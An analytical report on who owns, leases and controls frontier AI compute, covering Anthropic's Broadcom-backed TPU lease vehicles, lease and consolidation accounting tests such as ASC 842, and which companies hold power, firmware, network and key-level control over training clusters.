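Anthropic's largest single commitment is about $161.2 billion in rent for TPUs that Broadcom produces. The leases last five years, and neither side can cancel except on default. In the two financings announced so far, a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) buys the chips and leases them out, with Broadcom as its supplier and backer, though press accounts usually call them leases with Broadcom.

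Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced the larger one, worth $63 billion, on October 26, 2026. It works like this:

1. The lenders commit money to a new SPV. Some hold first-lien debt, which the SPV must repay first if it has to sell its assets. Blackstone provides the committed part of the second-lien debt, which comes next in line.
2. The SPV uses the money to buy AI chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, with deliveries starting in 2027. It becomes the chip owner.
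3. The SPV leases the equipment to Anthropic and repays the lenders from the rent.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment goes up for sale. Broadcom makes up the difference between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

Suppose Anthropic defaults with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion. The guaranteed level is 72.5% of $40 billion, or $29 billion, so Broadcom pays the $9 billion difference. The lenders lose the remaining $11 billion, and the second-lien lenders bear that loss first.

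Broadcom's promise matters because if the vehicle repossessed these chips, it would have trouble finding another customer for them, even with clear title. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's processors because fewer companies are set up to use them.

Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can also cover eligible lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares). If it does, Broadcom will have sold the chips, backed most of the debt that bought them and lent Anthropic money to pay for using them, all without having to run any computers for Anthropic.

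#### Reconciling the figures

An earlier SPV, financed by Apollo and Blackstone, borrowed about $35 billion, with a Broadcom backstop of up to $29 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the total at roughly $36 billion, in three slices of about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. The slices add up to $35.5 billion, so rounding explains the difference.

The first-lien debt in the $63 billion deal was about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the financing, according to Reuters' sources cited in Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). According to the lenders' announcement, Broadcom's support equals the first-lien portion, which matches Fortune's figure of about $43 billion for the maximum support. These figures also fit the 72.5% formula if about $60 billion, rather than the full $63 billion, is outstanding once the equipment is running.

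The two deals together raised about $98 billion, and Broadcom backs close to three-quarters of it. That is much less than the $161.2 billion in rent, so similar financings may follow. Fortune also gives a lower figure for the lease payments, $125.2 billion before interest. The $36 billion gap is close to the size of the first vehicle, so the lower figure possibly leaves out the first batch of leases, but this is a guess.

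Reports of who ordered the chips don't reliably show who owns them. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic places $21 billion order for Google chips via Broadcom* described Anthropic as purchasing racks of TPUs. If those racks later went through one of the vehicles, Anthropic placed the order but somebody else took title. Company filings can also omit the user's name. Broadcom named Anthropic in its press release on the $35 billion deal but, as Cape Fear Advisors found, wrote only "a customer" in the securities filing for its guarantee.

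### Anthropic Direct

Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases computing equipment, and outside partners provide the property, power and data-center operations. Its stated aim is to depend less on cloud companies that also sell competing AI models. Anthropic told investors that it was moving from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and directly leased chips.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as Anthropic's own data centers. They are its own in the sense that it decides what goes into them. Other companies will own the buildings, and another company will also own the leased TPUs.

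In one such lease, TeraWulf, a data-center developer, has leased about 401 megawatts in Hawesville, Kentucky, to Anthropic for 20 years, with no cloud company in between. Delivery is due between late 2027 and early 2028. Since the TPU leases last only five years, a building like this could hold three or four successive sets of chips, each with a different owner, while the landlord and tenant stay the same.

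A lab can also use a site where one company is the developer and another runs the AI clusters. Hut 8 (2025), an energy and data-center developer, announced that it would develop the River Bend site in Louisiana for Anthropic's use, starting with 245 megawatts of IT power. Its partner there is Fluidstack, which builds AI clusters and will operate the ones at River Bend. Hut 8 also granted the tenant a right of first offer on up to 1,000 megawatts more at the site, and it may develop another 1,050 megawatts with Anthropic elsewhere. If Fluidstack holds the lease, Anthropic rents through an intermediary, as OpenAI does at Abilene.

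According to Augment, the first vehicle's TPUs were due to go to Louisiana, New York, Texas and Indiana, so some may end up at River Bend, in Louisiana. Hut 8 would then be the site's developer, an SPV would own the chips, Fluidstack would operate the hardware and Anthropic would use it. At New Carlisle, Amazon is the developer, chip owner and hardware operator.

Theseus Infrastructure, a platform dating from August 2026, brings in two large investors, Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC. If it owns sites, it would be a landlord much like the joint venture at Abilene, and someone else could still own the chips.

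### OpenAI's newer sites

Less is public about OpenAI's contracts because it has filed for a share offering only confidentially. In 2025 it was still mainly a cloud customer. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to press reports of its audited accounts cited by Cape Fear Advisors.

At least one of OpenAI's newer campuses seems to follow the Abilene pattern, with Oracle between the site and the lab. In September 2026 Oracle invoked force majeure over a New Mexico campus meant to supply OpenAI. Environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had complicated Oracle's efforts to secure power, according to Raimonde in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. A force majeure clause excuses a company from its own contractual obligations because of events beyond its control, so Oracle evidently has obligations at the site. This is weaker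 evidence than a lease, and it doesn't show who will own the chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be moving toward different arrangements. OpenAI gets a dedicated campus through a cloud company at Abilene, and apparently also in New Mexico, while Anthropic is trying to get some of its campuses without going through a cloud company.

### Which suppliers still look like cloud providers?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic a computing service under their ordinary cloud brands, and they run the machines even though Anthropic has a minimum bill. Oracle does the same for OpenAI. Nscale and Lambda also sell computing as a service, even where they rent the building.

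SpaceX looks like a cloud provider with very few customers, although it is a less obvious case because it built the clusters for itself. It owns the chips, charges by the month and calls the contract a cloud services agreement.

The chip-leasing vehicle owns the processors, but it exists to hold them and repay its lenders. Broadcom is a manufacturer and guarantor, AMD is a hardware supplier on the published terms, and TeraWulf is a landlord.

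Under Anthropic Direct, the best candidate for the role of cloud provider is whichever company operates the clusters, such as Fluidstack at River Bend. How well Fluidstack fits that role depends on how much it runs. If it only installs and repairs servers, it is closer to a maintenance contractor. Anthropic already has its own software for distributing work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. If Anthropic also ran the cluster software at a site, it would be doing most of what a cloud provider does, with itself as the only customer.

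This arrangement could soon supply much of Anthropic's compute. 22V Research (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Based on a Broadcom investor call, it puts Anthropic's demand for Broadcom's chips at 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. Some of those chips may reach Anthropic through Google's cloud, but the signed equipment leases already exceed the minimum on any of Anthropic's cloud contracts.

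## What do accounting rules say about who controls a cluster?

When a company pays to use computers, its accountants have to decide whether it is buying a service or has taken control of someone else's machines. If it is buying a service, it records the cost as it uses the service. If it controls particular machines, it has a lease and generally has to put both an asset and a liability on its balance sheet, unless the lease lasts 12 months or less. The contract's title doesn't determine the answer, so a "cloud services agreement" can contain a lease. Agreeing to buy everything a plant produces doesn't necessarily make a contract a lease either.

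The US rules for leases are in ASC 842, a standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Companies in most other large economies use IFRS 16, from the International Accounting Standards Board, which defines a lease in nearly the same way. Another US standard, ASC 810, covers when one company controls another, which matters if a joint venture or an SPV owns the campus or the chips.

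### The test for a lease

Under both lease standards, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time in return for payment. Deloitte's *3.2 Definition of a Lease*, part of the accounting firm's guide to ASC 842, breaks this into three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The contract depends on an identified asset. It can name the asset, for example by serial number, or there may be only one asset that could do the job. The condition fails if the supplier has a "substantive" right to substitute another asset. To have one, the supplier must be able to make the swap throughout the contract and must stand to gain more from it than it costs.
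- The customer gets substantially all of the economic benefits from using the asset, which Deloitte generally takes to mean at least 90%.
- The customer has the right to direct how and for what purpose to use the asset.

A contract can identify an asset without naming it. Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset* gives the example of a health-care company that stores patient data in a supplier's server farm. The contract doesn't say which farm, but it implicitly specifies one because only one of the supplier's farms meets the security requirements. When a customer gets only part of an asset, that part can still be an identified asset if it is physically separate, such as one floor of a building, or if it makes up nearly all of the asset's capacity. In Deloitte's pipeline example, 93% of the capacity qualifies and 26% doesn't.

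A lab could therefore lease one hall of servers on a campus with several users. A promise of half the computing capacity at Fairwater probably wouldn't be a lease if Microsoft could choose which machines provided it and reassign them when that suited the company.

Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset* lists the decisions that usually show who directs an asset's use. They are decisions about whether, when and where the asset produces output, what it produces, and how much. Operating and maintaining the asset normally don't count, because they depend on those larger decisions. For example, a trucking company's choice of route matters only if the customer decides to send the truck.

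On an AI campus, a lab directs the use of the chips when it chooses which model to train or pauses a training run to answer users' requests. Replacing failed servers and keeping the cooling on are operating decisions, so an operator could have hundreds of technicians on site and still not control the cluster in the accounting sense.

### How a cloud contract can contain a lease

Servers are among the standard examples of leases that companies can miss inside service contracts. Deloitte's *Technology Industry Accounting Guide* (2023) lists signs for and against a lease in a cloud contract. The main ones are:

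| Condition | Signs of a lease | Signs of a service |
|---|---|---|
| Identified asset | The server is dedicated to the customer, and the supplier can replace it only for maintenance or upgrades | The customer shares the server, or the supplier can cheaply move the customer elsewhere without permission |
| Economic benefits | The supplier can't give unused capacity to anyone else | The supplier can sell unused capacity |
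| Direction of use | The customer decides what data goes on the server, how much and when | The supplier sets those limits, beyond what it needs to protect its equipment |

Most ordinary cloud rental falls in the right-hand column. A cluster built for one lab probably falls mostly in the left.

A take-or-pay contract doesn't by itself make the customer a lessee. Under the standard that ASC 842 replaced, a customer could have a lease just by taking nearly all of an asset's output under certain pricing terms. FASB dropped that rule because it considered the customer's benefits but not its power to direct the asset's use. Deloitte describes a utility that buys all the electricity from a gas plant and pays $300,000 a month to reserve it. The utility gets nearly all the benefits, but if it has to accept whatever the plant produces, it may not control the plant. If it could decide when the plant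 runs and how much it generates, it would have a much better claim to control.

A company that bought all the answers from a supplier's own AI model would be like that utility. A lab that loads its own software and starts and stops its own jobs is more like a customer that can decide when the plant runs.

Some parts of the test are unsettled. Deloitte reports that accountants disagree about whether data on how a customer uses an asset counts as an economic benefit. If it does, a cloud company that keeps valuable usage data could argue that its customer doesn't get substantially all the benefits, and so doesn't have a lease. Companies also report similar facilities differently. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) found that PayPal includes data centers among its leases, while its competitor Block records the cost of similar third-party facilities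 under product development expenses. Different contracts may explain this, but an outsider can't tell from the labels alone.

### When a lease is close to a purchase

In the US, a customer with a lease then has to classify it as a finance lease or an operating lease. A finance lease is close to buying the asset on credit. Both kinds go on the balance sheet, but a finance lease puts more of the cost in the early years, while an operating lease usually spreads it evenly. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five criteria:

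1. The customer gets title by the end of the lease.
2. The customer has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
3. The lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life. ASC 842 allows companies to treat 75% as the cutoff.
4. The present value of the payments, plus any resale value the customer guarantees, is substantially all of the asset's fair value. The usual cutoff is 90%.
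5. The asset is so specialized that its owner is not expected to have an alternative use for it when the lease ends.

Under IFRS 16, customers don't distinguish between operating and finance leases, and they account for nearly all leases much as US companies account for finance leases. The asset's owner has to classify the lease under both IFRS 16 and the US standard.

Data-center buildings have much longer useful lives than the chips inside them. *Building the AI Backbone* (2026), by the accounting consultancy Uniqus, gives 25 to 40 years for depreciating the buildings. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), by the credit-rating agency Moody's, gives four to six years for the key technology inside. Suppose a lab rents a building for 15 years and the chips in it for five. To apply the fourth criterion as well, suppose the building and the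 chips cost $10 billion each, rent is due at the end of each year, and the discount rate is 6%.

| | Building | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lease term | 15 years | 5 years |
| Economic life | 40 years | 6 years |
| Share of life covered | 37.5% | 83% |
| Annual rent | $0.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Present value of rent | $7.8 billion (78% of cost) | $9.7 billion (97% of cost) |
| Likely classification | Operating lease | Finance lease |

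For accounting purposes, the lab would be a tenant of the building but something close to the buyer of the chips, even though other companies have title to both. The building's classification would be the same with a 25-year life, since the 15-year lease would cover 60% of it. The chips' classification is more sensitive to their assumed life. With a seven-year life, the lease would cover only 71% of it, and the classification would depend on the other criteria.

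These terms resemble those of some real leases. Hut 8's River Bend lease has a 15-year base term, according to filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet*, and Anthropic's TPU leases last five years. But in practice the building and the chips often have different lessees. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies Fluidstack as the tenant at River Bend and four other sites meant for Anthropic, which rents from Fluidstack.

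A single-tenant campus may not meet the fifth criterion, even though the landlord built it for one user, because it may still suit another tenant. Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion after Oracle and OpenAI dropped it, which suggests that a landlord there could find another use for an AI building.

The criterion is harder to apply to chips, especially TPUs, which fewer companies are set up to use. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* (2026) treats the main question for lenders as whether customers would still pay an attractive price for the chips after the first contract, not whether the chips would still work. The accounting question is slightly different, because a low rent from a second customer would hurt the lenders, but the chips would still have an alternative use.

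### Who controls a building before it is finished?

A tenant can control a building for accounting purposes while the landlord is still constructing it. It then has to record the construction cost as its own asset, even if the landlord raised the money. When the building is finished, the accountants test whether the tenant has in effect sold it to the landlord and leased it back. Under ASC 842, any one of these is enough for control:

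- The tenant has the right to obtain the partly built structure at any point, for example by paying the landlord for it.
- The landlord can legally demand payment for work done so far and has no alternative use for the building.
- The tenant owns the land and the building, or controls the land and hasn't leased it to the landlord for substantially all of the building's economic life.

The list doesn't include choosing the design or signing the lease before construction starts, so a tenant can specify every cable and cooling pipe in a build-to-suit campus without controlling the construction.

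If a tenant doesn't control a building's construction, the lease stays off its balance sheet until the tenant can start using the building. Moody's counted $969 billion of lease commitments at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle in their latest filings at the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, and the companies won't get some of those buildings for two or three years. Balance sheets are therefore a poor guide to how much computing capacity a company will soon have, although the notes to the accounts give the total lease commitments.

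### Who controls the company that owns the campus?

Under ASC 810, a company may have to consolidate a separate legal entity, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own balance sheet. A majority of the shares usually decides this. It doesn't work well for a thinly funded SPV, where contracts can give the real power and risk to someone who owns few or no shares. Accountants call this kind of entity a variable interest entity (VIE) and look for its primary beneficiary, the party that has both:

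- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance;
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

The VIE test differs from the lease test in two ways that matter for a campus. The exposure it requires can be much smaller than the lease test's "substantially all" of the benefits. Operating and maintenance decisions, which usually matter little in the lease test, can also amount to control of a VIE if they most affect its performance.

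Sometimes nobody is the primary beneficiary. Equinix, a data-center company, told investors that it doesn't consolidate certain joint ventures because the major decisions generally need its partners' consent as well as its own. CoreWeave, a cloud company, doesn't consolidate some of its landlords because it lacks power over their most important activities. A regulator looking for a single controller could likewise find none if several companies had to agree on every important decision.

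#### Meta's Hyperion campus

The best-known test of these rules is Hyperion, Meta's data-center campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta put it into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, which also invested in Abilene. The venture will own the campus that Meta uses. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Constellation Research. The estimated development cost is about $27 billion.

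Meta's leases start in 2029 and last four years, with options to renew up to a total of 20 years. Meta has initially committed to about $12.3 billion of payments. A landlord wouldn't normally build something this expensive for a four-year lease, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap, provided certain other conditions are met. The agreed amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta left when the agreed amount was $24 billion and the campus was worth $15 billion, it could owe $9 billion.

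Lenders competed for the deal mainly because of this guarantee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). Because the guarantee could make Meta bear large losses, Meta almost certainly meets the second condition for a primary beneficiary. Whether it should consolidate the venture therefore depends on who has power over the venture's most important activities.

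Meta concluded that it wasn't the primary beneficiary. Its auditor, EY, accepted this but listed it as a critical audit matter, saying it was "especially challenging" to audit because of the judgment needed to determine which activities mattered most. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) gives the main reason for doubt, which is that Meta knows how to run data centers and Blue Owl is an investment company. Meta looks like the party in control if the venture's success depends mostly on running the site well, but the 80% owner has a better claim if success depends more on financing decisions and on selling or re-letting the campus after Meta leaves.

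Press accounts disagree about how much it means that EY labeled the deal a critical audit matter. Longport's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, calls it extremely rare for an auditor to flag a specific high-profile deal of a large client. Deep Quarry's *Beyond the hype* argues that most critical audit matters just identify complicated accounting. Deep Quarry's reading fits better, since EY approved the treatment. But the label shows that careful accountants could disagree about who controls Hyperion.

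The guarantee isn't on Meta's balance sheet either. Under US rules, a tenant records a liability for this kind of guarantee only when a payout is probable, and it counts rent for future renewals only when it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. If Meta thought it had a 60% chance of renewing, it would record neither the rent for the renewal period, because renewal isn't reasonably certain, nor a payout, because leaving isn't probable. Yet it would have to renew or leave, and either could cost billions of dollars. Moody's says it may adjust its own measure of Meta's debt for this reason. IFRS 16 is stricter because it requires a tenant to count whatever it expects to pay under the guarantee.

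Meta's report for September 2025 called the Hyperion leases operating leases, but its annual report left out the word "operating". The omission may mean nothing. Meta doesn't have to settle the classification until the leases begin, and the guarantee could affect it, because guaranteed resale value counts toward the fourth criterion. In the building example above, a $5 billion guarantee at the end of year 15 would add about $2.1 billion of present value, which would raise the total from 78% of the cost to 99% and turn an operating lease into a finance lease.

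### Abilene, New Carlisle and the TPU leases

Applying these tests to the campuses involves a lot of inference, because the companies publish totals and the tests depend on the details of each contract.

Oracle's rental of the Abilene buildings is almost certainly a lease, because the buildings are specific, Oracle is apparently the only tenant, and it decides what to put in them. The 15-year term suggests an operating lease, as in the worked example. Oracle reported $260 billion of additional lease commitments that had not begun by May 31, 2026, nearly all for data centers and with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its disclosure doesn't name the sites, but the Abilene buildings already in use by then should have been on its balance sheet, not in that total. Oracle probably doesn't consolidate the venture that owns the buildings, for the same reason that CoreWeave doesn't consolidate its landlords.

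Oracle's contract with OpenAI probably contains a lease of the computers as well. OpenAI is the only known user and decides what to run. Oracle would struggle to move OpenAI's work to several hundred thousand equivalent chips elsewhere, let alone profit from doing so. If this is right, accountants would conclude that OpenAI controls the use of computers that Oracle owns, houses and operates. A clause that let Oracle sell idle capacity to others could change that conclusion.

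It is less clear whether Anthropic leases New Carlisle. Amazon presumably records the site as its own property. Anthropic is the only user that Epoch AI lists, but the published terms of its contract with Amazon specify a minimum spend but no particular building. If Amazon can move Anthropic's work to other Trainium sites when this saves money, the contract is a service, even if Amazon never does so. If only New Carlisle can supply what Anthropic needs, the contract could contain a lease. An exclusive user can therefore be a lessee at one campus and a cloud customer at another that looks similar.

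Anthropic's accounts show that by June 30, 2026 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. The TPU leases account for at most about $161 billion of this before interest, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* puts the TeraWulf lease in Kentucky at about $19 billion. Interest and other building leases could explain much of the remaining sum of around $140 billion, but Anthropic may also have concluded that some of its contracts for computing capacity contain leases.

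The five-year TPU leases are the clearest case for a finance lease. If five years of rent on the first batch repays nearly all of its SPV's debt, the present value of that rent must be close to the cost of the racks. The lease would then meet the fourth criterion, whatever useful life the accountants assigned to the chips.

When a lease starts, Anthropic records an asset and a liability for its own payments. It would add the SPV's debt only if it were the SPV's primary beneficiary, a question Cape Fear Advisors left open in July 2026. Anthropic decides which models to run, but that doesn't obviously give it power over the SPV, whose main business is collecting rent and recovering value from the racks. Apollo sponsors the SPV and would absorb its first losses. Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks if Anthropic defaults. Apollo therefore seems a likelier primary beneficiary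 than Anthropic, though the contracts could support a different conclusion.

| | Disclosed or reported | Inferred accounting treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene buildings | 15-year lease to Oracle | Operating lease; Oracle doesn't consolidate the landlord |
| Abilene computers | Oracle rents servers to OpenAI | Contains a lease to OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | Minimum-spend cloud contract with Anthropic | Amazon's own property; lease or service depends on Amazon's right to substitute |
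| TPUs | Five-year leases to Anthropic from an SPV | Finance lease; Anthropic doesn't consolidate the SPV |

### US tax law draws the line elsewhere

US tax law has its own test for separating leases from service contracts, in section 7701(e) of the tax code. A contract that calls itself a service can still be a lease after weighing all the relevant factors, including whether:

- the customer has physical possession of the property;
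- the customer controls it;
- the customer has a significant economic or possessory interest in it;
- the provider avoids any real financial risk if it fails to perform;
- the provider doesn't use the property at the same time to serve unrelated customers;
- the price isn't much higher than the property's rental value.

No single factor decides the result, and OpenAI's contract at Abilene would probably have factors on both sides. Nobody else uses the computers and OpenAI decides what they run, but Oracle possesses them and the price presumably includes a lot of service.

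In January 2025 the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service finalized a much simpler rule that classifies all cloud transactions as services. In a cloud transaction, a customer gets on-demand access over a network to hardware, digital content or similar resources. The rule applies mainly to cross-border taxation. A 2019 proposal would have classified these transactions as either leases or services, using factors like those in section 7701(e).

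Under the Treasury's 2025 tax rule, a lab that reaches a dedicated cluster through a cloud company's network would probably be buying a service, even if its accountants treat the same contract as a lease. Renting racks and putting them in a building the lab chooses is harder to describe as on-demand network access, and would probably fall outside the rule. The tax and accounting answers can both be correct, because the Treasury wanted an easy way to classify payments and FASB wanted investors to see a company's obligations. A lab's tax return therefore can't show that the lab is only a cloud customer for oversight purposes.

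### What could a regulator borrow?

The most useful part of the lease test is determining who has the right to direct the use of the chips. Whoever can change what a cluster computes, and when, is the party a regulator would want to ask about a training run. The test identifies that party even when another company owns the machines and a third runs them. Companies have to apply the test when they sign a contract, and their auditors can check the result. A regulator could request that analysis, including any substitution rights, at little extra cost to the company.

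Accounting rules on who controls a cluster would still leave out the companies that can stop it by cutting off its power or network. The lease test gives little weight to operating rights, and control of physical access doesn't decide the result.

The thresholds are also wrong for this purpose. A lab that uses 85% of a very large cluster may have no lease of the whole, but it can train nearly the same model as a lab that uses 95%. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX can end at such short notice that, even if they contain leases, the 12-month exemption may keep them off its balance sheet, although the chips are just as powerful as they would be under a longer lease. Companies generally reassess whether a contract contains a lease only when they modify it, so the analysis could be years old.

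Companies can also write contracts to get around the rules. FASB tightened the test for substitution rights partly to stop suppliers from inserting clauses they would never use. Deloitte warns that, on one reading of ASC 842, a company could keep a contract from counting as a lease by adding years at the end in which the customer gets less of the asset. A regulator that copied the lease test would give labs and cloud companies a reason to write such clauses to avoid oversight too.

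Companies disclose what is material to their own investors, which can hide the largest deals. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google and Amazon included their big compute contracts with Anthropic in company-wide totals in their filings, while TeraWulf, a much smaller company, named Anthropic and gave the size and location of its lease. For oversight, companies should disclose the most detail about the biggest clusters.

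## Who controls the hardware, firmware, network and software?

Control of an AI cluster can mean the power to shut it all down, to stop one job while the others keep running, or to change what the machines compute. On a single-tenant campus, different companies usually hold these powers.

Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have published little about who holds the passwords and controls the switches at particular campuses, so most conclusions have to come from how their cloud products, and data-center equipment in general, normally work.

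### Power, cooling and physical access

A building operator can shut down a hall by opening its circuit breakers. Turning off the cooling works almost as well, because AI servers give off so much heat that they soon slow down and then switch themselves off. At Abilene, Crusoe runs the buildings, and Oracle's computers can't operate without them. When the cooling failed there in winter, several buildings went offline.

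Cutting power or cooling is a crude way to stop a particular job. Breakers control whole rows or halls of servers, but a training run may span many halls, and several smaller jobs may share one. A power cut also doesn't necessarily destroy the job, because developers regularly save checkpoints during long training runs. A checkpoint is a copy of the partly trained model and everything else needed to resume. The lab loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, and it can continue on other machines if it has them and can still access the checkpoint.

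Someone at the racks can pull cables, take out parts or attach a device, but can't log in without a password or key. The building operator normally controls the guards and the gate, and the hardware operator decides who may open the racks. Under Anthropic Direct, outside partners run the data centers, so the people working at the racks may work for neither the lab nor the chip owner.

### Management controllers and firmware

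Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that keeps running when the main processors are off. An administrator can use it to switch the server on or off, load a different operating system, or replace the firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. Anyone who can log in to all the management controllers in a cluster can shut down any or all of its servers remotely.

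Cloud companies normally keep access to a server's management controller for themselves, even on bare metal. The customer controls the operating system, but to restart a dead server it must send a request to the provider's system, which passes the command to the controller. The main reason is security, since a customer who could rewrite the firmware might leave malicious code behind for the next customer. That reason is weaker on a campus with one user for many years, and a large lab might negotiate for more access. No published contract shows who has this access at Abilene.

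AI processors have their own firmware. Nvidia's recent chips load only firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed. The cloud company chooses when to install an update, but neither it nor the lab can write one. Nvidia could therefore release firmware that restricted what its chips do, but the hardware operator would have to install it. Amazon designs the Trainium chips and operates the hardware, so it could presumably write and install such firmware itself.

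The driver sits above the firmware, and the operating system uses it to send work to the chip. The lab usually installs the driver itself, whether it rents bare metal or a virtual machine.

### Nitro and similar systems

A cloud company needs some way to manage a server while a customer has the run of it. Clouds used to do this with software on the server's main processors. Amazon moved most of that work onto separate hardware, which it calls Nitro. The system has three parts:

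- Nitro cards handle the server's network and storage traffic. The customer's software finds what looks like an ordinary network adapter and disk, but the traffic goes through a card that Amazon controls.
- A security chip prevents the server's main processors from altering the firmware, and checks the firmware at startup.
- A small hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines. Bare-metal servers run without it but keep the cards and the security chip.

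Project Rainier almost certainly uses Nitro, although Amazon's account of the project doesn't mention it. Rainier is part of EC2, and Amazon has built its newer EC2 servers around Nitro for years.

Amazon says Nitro has no login that lets an employee enter a running server and read the customer's memory. Staff manage servers through a fixed set of logged commands, which include stopping a machine and disconnecting it. Amazon has therefore kept strong power to stop Anthropic's work but deliberately given its staff very little power to alter it. These limits constrain Amazon's employees more than the company itself, which writes the Nitro software and could in principle change the commands.

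Other providers use similar designs. Oracle runs its network virtualization on hardware outside the customer's server, so it can rent out bare-metal servers without trusting the software customers run on them. Microsoft's equivalent is Azure Boost, and Nvidia sells cards called BlueField that smaller clouds can use in the same way. In each case, a customer with full administrator rights on a server can't stop the provider from disconnecting it.

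### Bare metal and managed services

Suppose a cloud company wants to stop one training run. What it can do depends on how much of the software it runs.

On bare metal, the lab installs the operating system and holds the administrator password. The provider can turn off servers, disconnect them, or take them back and wipe them, but it has no ordinary way to list the programs running on a server or stop one of them.

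On a virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor runs underneath the lab's operating system, so the provider can pause or delete the whole virtual machine. A hypervisor can also, in principle, read or change what is in memory, which is why Amazon designed its Nitro system to keep employees from using the hypervisor that way.

On a managed service, the provider also runs the scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, which queues jobs and assigns machines to them. The provider can therefore cancel a job by name, lower its priority or put someone else's job ahead of it.

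Oracle offers its large Nvidia clusters as bare metal, and OpenAI probably gets the Abilene servers in that form, though neither company has published the technical terms. A managed service would make it much easier for Oracle to stop one job without affecting the rest, but would barely change its ability to shut OpenAI out altogether.

### The network as a brake

Microsoft explains that each chip in a training run processes a slice of the data and then has to share its results with all the others before the model updates. One slow part leaves the rest idle, so a network operator could stall a run by disconnecting a small share of its machines, without touching the lab's software.

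The stall might not last, because training software can drop the missing machines and resume from the latest checkpoint on the rest. To keep the run stopped, the operator would have to know which machines the lab had moved it to, or disconnect so many that too few were left to continue it.

A network operator could also limit the size of a job instead of stopping it. At Project Rainier, according to Amazon, each UltraServer joins four 16-chip servers over fast links called NeuronLinks. A separate network, Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects the UltraServers within and between data centers. Half a million chips would make about 7,800 UltraServers. If Amazon blocked traffic between the UltraServers but kept their outside connections open, Anthropic would have thousands of separate 64-chip machines. A frontier training run would be impractical, but the machines could still answer users' requests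 with any model that fit on 64 chips. This is an inference from the layout, and Amazon hasn't described any such plan.

The network between Fairwater's sites gives Microsoft a similar means of control. Microsoft has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for its AI wide-area network, and it tunes the software that directs the traffic. It could close the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta, confining a training run to one site while both kept working, without help from the lab or from QTS, the Atlanta landlord.

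### Encryption keys and model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable code can run the model, so labs encrypt stored copies, and whoever has the keys decides who can use those copies.

If the cloud company runs the service that stores the encryption keys, it can block the lab's access to them. The lab would then have trouble loading that copy of the model onto any machine, although copies already in the chips' memory would keep working until a restart. If the lab keeps the keys on its own equipment and has another copy of the weights elsewhere, it still has the model even if the cloud company takes away the machines.

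Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect them while the chips are using them, but recent Nvidia processors offer confidential computing, which blocks the host server from reading the processor's memory. The processor can also prove which firmware it is running before the lab releases a key. This would remove much of a cloud company's technical ability to alter the lab's work, though the company could still turn off the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they use confidential computing for training at these campuses.

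Encryption keys also limit what a lender can recover. If Anthropic defaulted and the chip-leasing SPV repossessed its TPUs, the SPV would get the racks but not the model. The chips lose the data in their memory when the power goes off, and an encrypted disk can't be read without the key.

### Four arrangements compared

In the table, "documented" means a company has stated the fact publicly, in a prospectus or elsewhere, and "inferred" means the fact follows from how the product or contract normally works. "Unknown" means neither kind of evidence clearly identifies one company.

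| Level | New Carlisle: Amazon for Anthropic | Abilene: Oracle for OpenAI | Fairwater: Microsoft for several users | Leased TPUs for Anthropic in a partner's building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Amazon (cooling documented, power inferred) | Crusoe (documented) | Microsoft in Wisconsin, QTS in Atlanta (inferred); cooling designed by Microsoft (documented) | Partner (documented) |
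| Physical access | Amazon (inferred) | Crusoe at the gate, Oracle at the racks (inferred) | Microsoft, with QTS at the gate in Atlanta (inferred) | Partner (inferred) |
| Management controllers and server firmware | Amazon, through Nitro (inferred) | Oracle (inferred) | Microsoft (inferred) | Unknown |
| Accelerator firmware | Amazon writes and installs it (inferred) | Nvidia writes it, Oracle installs it (inferred) | Nvidia writes it, Microsoft installs it (inferred) | Unknown |
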